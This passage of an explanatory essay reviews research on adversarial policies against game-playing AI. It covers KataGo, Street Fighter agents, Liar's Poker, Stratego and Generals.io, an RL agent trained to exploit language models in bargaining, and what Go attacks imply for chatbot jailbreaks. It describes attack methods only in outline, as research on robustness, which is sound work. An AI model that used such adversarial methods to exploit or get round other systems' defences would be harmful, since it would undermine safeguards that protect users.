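An attack's success is also harder to interpret outside zero-sum games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that in a game where agents can gain by cooperating, an ordinary adversary can reduce any victim's score to zero by refusing to collect coins. A zero score is therefore not evidence that the victim plays badly. Adversaries trained by a method that prevents such sabotage found a real weakness. One victim relied on the two agents always stepping around each other clockwise, so they got stuck, each waiting for the other to move.

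### New adversaries against league-trained agents

If self-play against identical copies leaves blind spots, training against a variety of opponents might remove them. Tseng and colleagues call this a promising defence for Go but had not tested it. Ding (2026), in the thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, reports a test of the idea in the video game Street Fighter. The experiments first appeared in *FightLadder* (2024).

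The agents trained in several ways. In fictitious self-play, an agent plays against randomly chosen earlier versions of its opponent. A method called PSRO instead chooses opponents in the proportions that would be an equilibrium among the versions trained so far. League training adds agents trained only to beat the main agents or the rest of the population. In independent learning, two agents train against each other's current version.

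Ding took the highest-rated policy from each method, froze it, and trained a new adversary against it until the adversary stopped improving. The table shows how often the adversary won. The last row is for a policy trained only in the single-player game.

| Victim's training | Victim on the left | Victim on the right |
|---|---|---|
| League | 94% | 94% |
| PSRO | 97% | 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 100% | 95% |
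| Independent learning | 96% | 91% |
| Single-player only | 99% | 99% |

People could also beat these agents fairly consistently by combining a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks. Policies trained with league training and PSRO lost slightly less often than the single-player one, and Ding concludes from this that both methods improve robustness. But independent learning did about as well without any population.

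These results show that a varied population does not guarantee robustness, but they are weak evidence about what league training would do for a program as strong as KataGo, because the game's built-in computer opponents could beat most of the trained agents. The test is also unfair to two of the methods. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *NashPG* that the guarantees for population methods apply to an average over many policies, while Ding attacked single ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random between an always-rock, an always-paper and an always-scissors policy is unexploitable, yet each of those policies alone loses every game to the right reply. This objection matters less for league training, where the main agents practise against opponents trained specifically to beat them.

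Language models can be exploitable without self-play. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent in a bargaining game against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to exploit the model, and a similar experiment with GPT-5 nano had the same result. The agent had a fixed opponent, many games to learn from and a clear score. But nobody has shown that the models relied on a shortcut that fails in rare situations, and they may just have been poor bargainers.

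The same adversarial training failed against agents trained with Advantage Alignment. These agents play roughly tit for tat, so the most profitable reply is to cooperate, and the adversary learned to do that. An attacker can therefore practice extensively against a frozen copy of an agent without finding an exploit.

Some experiments give the attacker more power than a Go player has. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-play agents in seven small environments, trained with five algorithms, are brittle when an attacker removes some of their actions. In versions of Leduc poker, removing carefully chosen actions was 2.2 times as effective as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. A Go player can't normally forbid the opponent's moves, although the gift attack does something similar when it uses the superko rule to block a recapture.

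### Agents that have held up so far

Several recent agents were trained with methods that, unlike AlphaZero's, are designed to approach minimax play. The clearest test is in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit appears in everyone's hands combined. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly to play small versions of the game. Its training method came from DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues had suggested DeepNash as a model for more robust Go programs.

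Dewey and colleagues then trained adversaries against frozen copies of Solly. In the three-player game, where winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 per round, an adversary earned about 1.0 against a version from early in training, but only about 0.25 against later versions. In the two-player game, Solly still won 44% of 1,000 hands against its adversary. Giving the adversary a larger network didn't improve its results. Solly is therefore exploitable, but much less so than KataGo, and further self-play made it harder to exploit.

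Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern over a wider range of games. Their method lets each player improve its strategy but penalizes it for moving too far from a reference strategy, which is updated from time to time. In four games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, the largest with about 27 million distinguishable situations, exploitability fell to low levels. Population methods often improved more slowly, and in some games they ended up more exploitable. In larger games, such as Battleship and no-limit poker, the researchers had to use trained adversaries to measure exploitability.

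Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times the size of Go's, according to Tseng and colleagues. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, tested their Stratego program Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, gave him three weeks and 20 games to look for weaknesses, and paid him extra for each win. He won one game, drew four and lost 15.

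In a shorter version of Stratego, Niemeijer played 50 games against the program's network without search, winning 21 and losing 26. He then played 50 more against the program with search, which arranged its pieces the same way, and won 14. He may have learned something from the first 50 games, but not enough to offset the second opponent's greater strength.

Games against opponents who are looking for weaknesses provide much better evidence about whether a system is exploitable. DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games in 2022, but Sokota and colleagues point out that its opponents didn't know they were facing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy. They had no reason to look for a flaw they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

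Even so, 70 or 120 games are very few compared with the million that the cyclic adversary played, and people used KataGo for years without finding the attack. The same doubt applies to an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players move at the same time and see only part of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes training the agent by plain self-play, without a league. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test, but lost 18% of its rated games against people. Even a minimax player would lose some games in such a game, so those losses don't show that anyone found an exploit. Neither Straka and colleagues nor Sokota and colleagues report training an adversary against their finished program.

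An adversary that fails may only need more training. After patching the pass attack, the team that attacked KataGo began to doubt that its method would work again. One researcher recalled that they considered cancelling the training run and let it continue only because some of their computers were idle. A few days later, the adversary started winning.

### Is Go an easy case?

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be a favourable domain for robustness. Go programs are far stronger than people on average, an adversary has only a limited set of legal moves, and accuracy need not conflict with robustness. The defenders also knew which attack to expect, and it is simple enough that novices can quickly learn to stop it. If robustness is hard to achieve even in Go, they reason, it will probably be harder in more open-ended settings. Gleave told Scientific American that if researchers can't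 solve the problem in Go, there is little prospect of soon fixing jailbreaks, prompts that get chatbots to give harmful answers they were trained to withhold.

Stephen Casper, an outside researcher, told the magazine that the study is some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave robustly. Huan Zhang, another outside researcher, was more cautious about what it means for AI that outperforms people across the board. He thinks the main lesson is that we don't fully understand the systems we build today.

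Go has the advantages that Tseng and colleagues list, but some of them also help an attacker. The rules provide a perfect simulator, so an adversary can practise in private indefinitely, and each game ends with a clear result. A single large loss decides the game, however well the program played before it. In many other tasks, practice costs money or attracts attention, and the system may have time to recover from an error.

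Go also has no hidden information. A poker or Stratego program that always acts the same way reveals its cards or pieces, so developers of these programs use methods designed specifically for low exploitability. AlphaZero's training method was not designed for this. This may be why programs for larger games such as Stratego seem harder to exploit, which suggests that a game's size is a poor guide to how robust its programs will be.

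The failed defences also do not show how much a determined effort could achieve. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find new attacks more efficiently.

The comparison with chatbots is therefore loose. An attacker can send a chatbot almost any text, which makes the defender's job harder than in Go. But the company that runs the chatbot can watch for attacks and change the system, whereas KataGo had no such defense while an adversary was training against it. We can't infer from the failures in Go how exploitable a chatbot is, but they are a good reason not to assume that high average skill and a few simple repairs will be enough to protect other systems.

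### Predictions that could settle the matter

In the online discussion, a commenter asked people who expect further training to remove such flaws to make testable predictions before anyone builds superintelligent AI. The commenter suspected that many people in 2015 would have predicted that attacks on image classifiers would not carry over to game-playing agents, or to vastly superhuman Go programs. For example, people who expect training to remove the flaws could say whether they would now give odds of a thousand to one that 50 researcher-years of searching would find no new flaw in Go.

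Later results have partly answered this. The gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, appeared within a year of that discussion. The transformer's failure is also evidence against the flaw being specific to one type of network.

People who generalize from Go should make predictions too. The same commenter admitted that there is no good theory of when neural networks have such flaws. If all strong self-play agents can be exploited with little compute, an adversary trained with that little should beat Ataraxos or the Generals.io agent well over half the time. Both teams have released their code, and the tests would take little compute by the standards of the Go experiments. Ataraxos's main training run took 112 GPU-days, and the Generals.io agent took 28. The original cyclic adversary used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, and the same share here would be about 16 GPU-days for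 Ataraxos and 4 for the Generals.io agent. Failure at that budget would count against the claim that all such agents can be exploited with little compute, though it would not prove either agent safe.

The table shows how far each argument gets with the five claims. None of the four supports nearness, which the Go attacks don't measure.

| Argument | Claims it supports | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about all learned systems | None, without a further premise | No theorem covers every possible system |
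| KataGo as a counterexample | Existence, findability and cheapness | One superhuman program, which is enough to refute the general rule |
| A shared mechanism | Existence and findability; persistence after the repairs tried so far; cheapness in most cases | AlphaZero-style Go programs tested so far; other agents only if they meet the conditions |
| Go as an easy case | None directly; it makes existence and persistence more likely elsewhere | Systems that are harder to defend than Go programs in the ways that matter |
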